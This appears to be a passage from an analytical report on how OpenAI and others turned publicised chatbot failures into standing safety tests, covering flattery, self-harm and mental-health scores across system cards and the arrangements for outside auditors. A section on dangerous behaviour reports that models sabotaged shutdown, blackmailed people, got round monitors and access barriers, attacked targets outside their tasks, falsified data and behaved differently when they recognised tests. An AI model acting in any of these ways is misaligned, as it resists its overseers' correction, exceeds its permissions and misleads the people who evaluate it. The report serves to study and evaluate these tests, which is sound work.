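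The Google Photos case would pose the same problem. Blocking a label counts as a restriction, and Popchanovska and colleagues group restrictions with constructive measures that control risk. The entry would look the same whether Google had repaired the fault and restored the label in 2016 or kept the block permanently.

They suggest linking each response to what happened next, such as whether a similar incident recurred. Recurrence would be a weak measure on its own because it also depends on how many people use the product and whether reporters are still interested. Rerunning the original failure would be better. A team could draw 100 incidents at random, try to reproduce each one a year later with both the original and new wording, and report how many still occurred. That would give the share of lasting repairs to within about ten percentage points. Many incidents would be impossible to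 rerun because the product was gone or nobody had saved more than a screenshot. The team would have to report those separately, since counting them as repaired would overstate how much companies had fixed.

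## Company records of which failures became standing tests

News reports seldom show whether a company kept checking for a failure after the first complaints died down, but companies' own documents sometimes do. Comparing several system cards shows when a test appeared, whether it lasted and how later models scored. OpenAI publishes enough cards to follow a few tests from 2025 to late 2026.

OpenAI replaces its models every few months. Training a new model can bring back an old fault, and without a standing test the company may not notice until users complain again.

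### The flattery update and the promised checks

OpenAI said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the April 2025 update made it start flattering them. Users, not campaigners, exposed the failure, and OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how its review had missed it.

The update had done well in automated tests of its behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged flattery, but the company had not asked these testers to look for it and had no release test that measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had approved of it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

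The trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judged it using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, the training would make the model more flattering, and the flattery would raise its ratings in the trial.

OpenAI promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

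The promised test is hard to trace. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), a comparison of four AI developers, found that as of January 2026, OpenAI's technical documents discussed sycophancy, the industry's word for flattery. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no section on it, and neither does *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI still runs the test without publishing the results, decided that other tests cover the problem, or dropped the test.

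OpenAI's promise to explain its updates is easier to check, and the August card is some evidence that the company has kept it. The card covers a routine change of ChatGPT's default models and includes several scores that got worse.

### The addendum on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported new test results for an update made to ChatGPT earlier that month. OpenAI already had tests for self-harm, and the addendum introduced two others. The emotional reliance test checks whether the model encourages an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The mental health test covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

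| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm: user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

Each score is the share of answers that a grading model judged acceptable under OpenAI's policies. A score of 0.273 means that about 73% of answers failed. OpenAI deliberately built the tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so this score doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been failing 73% of users in distress.

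Choosing such cases can also exaggerate an improvement, because some of the failures will have happened by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.273 to 0.926, since nearly all the failures recurred when Lyu and colleagues repeated their prompts.

A more serious limitation is that OpenAI wrote the policies, chose the cases, trained the model and set up the grading. The addendum doesn't include the cases or their number, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or calculate a margin of error. It also doesn't disclose how closely the cases resembled the update's training examples.

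Human reviewers found a smaller improvement than the automated tests suggested. On the new tests, unacceptable answers fell by 95% for emotional reliance and by 90% for mental health. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that external experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39 to 52% fewer problems with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. The experts compared a different pair of models, so the results don't contradict each other, but the experts' figures are probably a better guide to what users would notice.

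OpenAI was under pressure from several sources at the time. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, sued the company in August 2025, and seven more plaintiffs sued within months. After the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into child safety, OpenAI appointed a council of eight experts on well-being. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also published its tests of ChatGPT that summer.

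The order of events suggests that OpenAI began this work before the lawsuit. In May 2025, it acknowledged in its account of the flattery episode that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. In early August, it wrote in GPT-5's original system card that it was developing better benchmarks for emotional distress. The Raine family sued later that month, and by October OpenAI was reporting a test for emotional reliance. The flattery episode therefore probably did the most to prompt that test, while the lawsuit and the inquiry may have made OpenAI finish both tests sooner and publish the results.

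OpenAI is unlikely to credit the lawsuit for its safety changes, because a company defending itself in court has an obvious reason to describe such changes as planned work. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility for the death while promising better responses to users who show signs of a crisis.

### What happened to the tests in later models

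OpenAI kept both tests but changed them substantially. By April 2026, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was using a simulated user to hold long conversations with each model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and to try to draw out a bad reply. The grader now judged every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests use a fixed dialogue and judge only the last one. The company explained that models were scoring too close to perfect on some earlier tests for the results to be useful.

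This made the tests more realistic, since guardrails often weaken in long conversations. It also means that nobody can compare the October 2025 scores with later ones. The GPT-5.6 card gives results on the newer tests for five generations of OpenAI's reasoning models:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
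| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

All three scores rose until GPT-5.4 and fell with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that July, the mental health score recovered completely and the emotional reliance score partly, but the self-harm score was the lowest of the five models. The share of unacceptable replies about self-harm had risen from 2.3% to 14.4% in two generations. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.947 on self-harm, so the decline did not extend to the whole family.

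A gap of 12 points matters more than it seems to, because a long conversation gives a model many chances to fail. If each reply were independent, the chance of getting through ten replies without a failure would be:

GPT-5.4: 0.977¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.856¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so the real chances are likely higher than this, especially for Sol. The simulated users were also much more persistent than most real ones, and such failures are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated from past ChatGPT traffic that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies, or 200 in every million, would break the company's mental-health rules, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

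Scores are also safer to compare within a single card than across cards. On OpenAI's standard self-harm test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.959 in the April card and 0.917 in the July card, although the scores for the three older models were identical in both. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from the latest version of each model and may differ from those at launch. So GPT-5.5 may have got worse after its release, or the test may have varied.

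### A release with a worse self-harm score

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with the new Sol (scores of 0.967 and 0.901). OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model anyway. It explained that a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and that it would continue to monitor the problem.

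This is close to the situation OpenAI described after the flattery episode, when it promised to block launches over indirect measurements even if user trials looked good. In the company's favour, the 2026 trial measured the harmful responses themselves, while the 2025 trial had measured whether users liked the model. The new score was also better than the 0.852 of a version OpenAI had released in May. But a test designed to catch this failure showed it getting worse, and OpenAI trusted the trial more.

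Whether that was reasonable depends on the size of the trial. Suppose bad responses about self-harm make up 0.02% of replies, the rate OpenAI estimated for mental health, and the new model increases them by half. In a trial with 100,000 replies from each model, OpenAI would expect 20 bad responses from the old model and 30 from the new one, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With a million replies from each, it would expect 200 and 300, and the difference would be unmistakable. ChatGPT has enough users for the larger trial, but OpenAI doesn't report how large its trial was.

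The August card was also the first to include tests specifically for users under 18. The model scored 0.808 on eating disorders, compared with 0.635 for the previous default. About one in five of its answers to these deliberately difficult prompts was still unacceptable. OpenAI states that none of the differences in this group of tests were statistically significant. A 17-point gap could be statistically insignificant only if the test had about 50 cases or fewer, which is very few to base a claim about teenagers' safety on.

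Two months later Common Sense Media published its much harsher assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) summarised the assessment as failures in five key areas. Both sets of tests can be accurate, because OpenAI measures compliance with its own policies, while Common Sense Media applies its own standard for what a teenager should get from a chatbot.

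### The tests after a year

OpenAI carried the mental-health tests over to its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and on all six tests for under-18s. The baseline for self-harm was the weak score from July, so beating it doesn't necessarily mean that Astra returned to the level of GPT-5.4. OpenAI also found that Astra refused harmless requests less often than before, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from making the model too cautious.

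OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, still list the simulated conversations, along with a newer test, MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI explains in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left out everyday stress and difficult relationships. The benchmark is open, so outsiders can run it on any company's model, but developers can also train on it.

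A year later, OpenAI was therefore still testing the subjects it had added in October 2025, with harder tests. This response is more lasting than blocking a few prompts, but the self-harm scores show that a standing test can reveal a decline without preventing it, and the company then has to decide what to do.

Independent testing supports part of OpenAI's account. In August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce published an evaluation of 77 AI model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes had trouble with fiction and roleplay about suicide. Improvement across so many versions makes it unlikely that OpenAI's scores rose only because it graded its own models. It also means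 that some of the progress was probably industry-wide rather than a response to pressure on one company.

A good response also requires more than recognising a crisis. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, described research finding that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. A test that checks whether a reply broke a rule could miss this failure, because a sympathetic reply with no phone number may not break any rule.

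### Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour

Some failure demonstrations concern risks that no ordinary user has encountered. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour and warns policymakers and the public about it, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, some of them even after being told to allow the shutdown. Critics suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the models, since they also had a task to finish. Palisade ran further tests with clearer instructions, and some models still resisted.

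Anthropic's blackmail experiments from the same year were an unusual demonstration because the company exposed failures in its own model as well as its competitors'. Although no one had accused it, the company responded with the training experiments that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

A response to Palisade is harder to identify. The GPT-5.6 card has no section on shutdown, although OpenAI could include such a test under another heading or run one privately. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added to its Frontier Safety Framework the risk that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down. Palisade's results may have contributed to that change, but researchers had already worried about the problem for many years.

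OpenAI's later tests cover a broader question, whether a model respects limits that get in the way of its task. The Astra card describes three such tests, with both models working at maximum effort and without the usual external safeguards:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a monitor that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
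| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI created the test with planted targets in response to a real incident rather than a campaigner's demonstration. Earlier models had misbehaved severely while working on difficult hacking problems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI built the first two tests in the table after Astra's training had finished. It did not create training exercises to match the planted-targets test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. Astra's scores are therefore better evidence of a general improvement than Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, which followed training on close copies of the test. However, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

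The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found failures in a different scenario, a new test based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A user who forgets to rule something out therefore gets much less protection.

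### Models that recognise a test

A low failure rate means less if the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers look for this evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, 41 to 51% of Astra's samples mentioned that it might be under evaluation, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and judged that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its character.

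OpenAI tried to separate the two explanations by simulating 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so recognising the test is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

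This check works only if a model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and can do more without writing any reasoning. So the check may have missed some awareness.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to believe the targets were fake, the results would exaggerate the danger. AISI is cautious about that explanation, because models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

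A campaign group that wants to know whether a frontier model has really changed would need scenarios that the developer has not seen and look like ordinary work. Creating them is much harder than rewording a question about diets, which is one reason some testers prefer to have the developer's cooperation.

### Access by agreement

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. An early version of the model, tested with its external filters off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the updated model refused every request in the set. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its findings on 2 December.

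A public demonstration could hardly have revealed this weakness in the model, because outsiders would have used the finished product, whose filters blocked the requests throughout. The weakness was also fixed before the public could use the model. But SecureBio reports the improvement on the same requests that had exposed the problem, so it is uncertain how well the fix works on other requests.

Testers give up some of their independence in exchange for such access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. It recommends that auditors choose their own criteria and disclose their financial ties. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from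 more of them, but the paper criticises the arrangements under which those organisations work.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside testers a more permanent position. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

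Delays in publishing a report could matter a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. A report published three months late would usually describe a model the company had already replaced. Google and OpenAI pointed to the same weakness in the March 2026 tests of violent scenarios.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can penalise the bank. METR can publish a critical report, but after that it relies on public pressure, as a campaign group does.

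Embedded testers can see unreleased models and internal decisions, and they can find faults while they are still easy to fix. Public testers don't need permission, so they can examine a company that would never give METR access, and they can publish the day they finish. Some groups combine the two approaches. For its mental-health evaluation, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots, and special access from three companies to study how the consumer apps differ from the developer interfaces. It then publicly named the models. Without the companies' help, its simulated users would have been less realistic, and companies could have dismissed the results more easily.

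### Test results and release decisions

A published score doesn't show that the company would have delayed a release over it. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. System cards rarely give the score at which the company would have held a model back, so readers can't tell whether the model had to pass a test or the company only recorded the result.

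Some evidence suggests that safety concerns affect OpenAI's schedule. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its training for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. OpenAI also introduced tests that Astra models had to pass before staff could use them, and stopped internal work that didn't meet the new rules. These measures concerned hacking and loss of control. In the clearest case on record involving self-harm, OpenAI released the August update despite a worse score.

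System cards also leave out cases in which a test led engineers to fix a model before its release. OpenAI writes cards for the models it releases, so if a candidate fails the emotional-reliance test in March and engineers retrain it until it passes in April, the card may report only the April score. The test will then seem to have changed nothing. Relying on the cards alone could therefore understate a test's influence as easily as overstate it.

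Companies could clear this up by publishing the pass mark before they run a test and, afterward, the scores of candidates that failed. An embedded assessor could help without revealing trade secrets by reporting how many releases each test had delayed in the past year. If the self-harm test had delayed none, despite scores as uneven as those of 2026, it would inform the public but do little to restrain the company.
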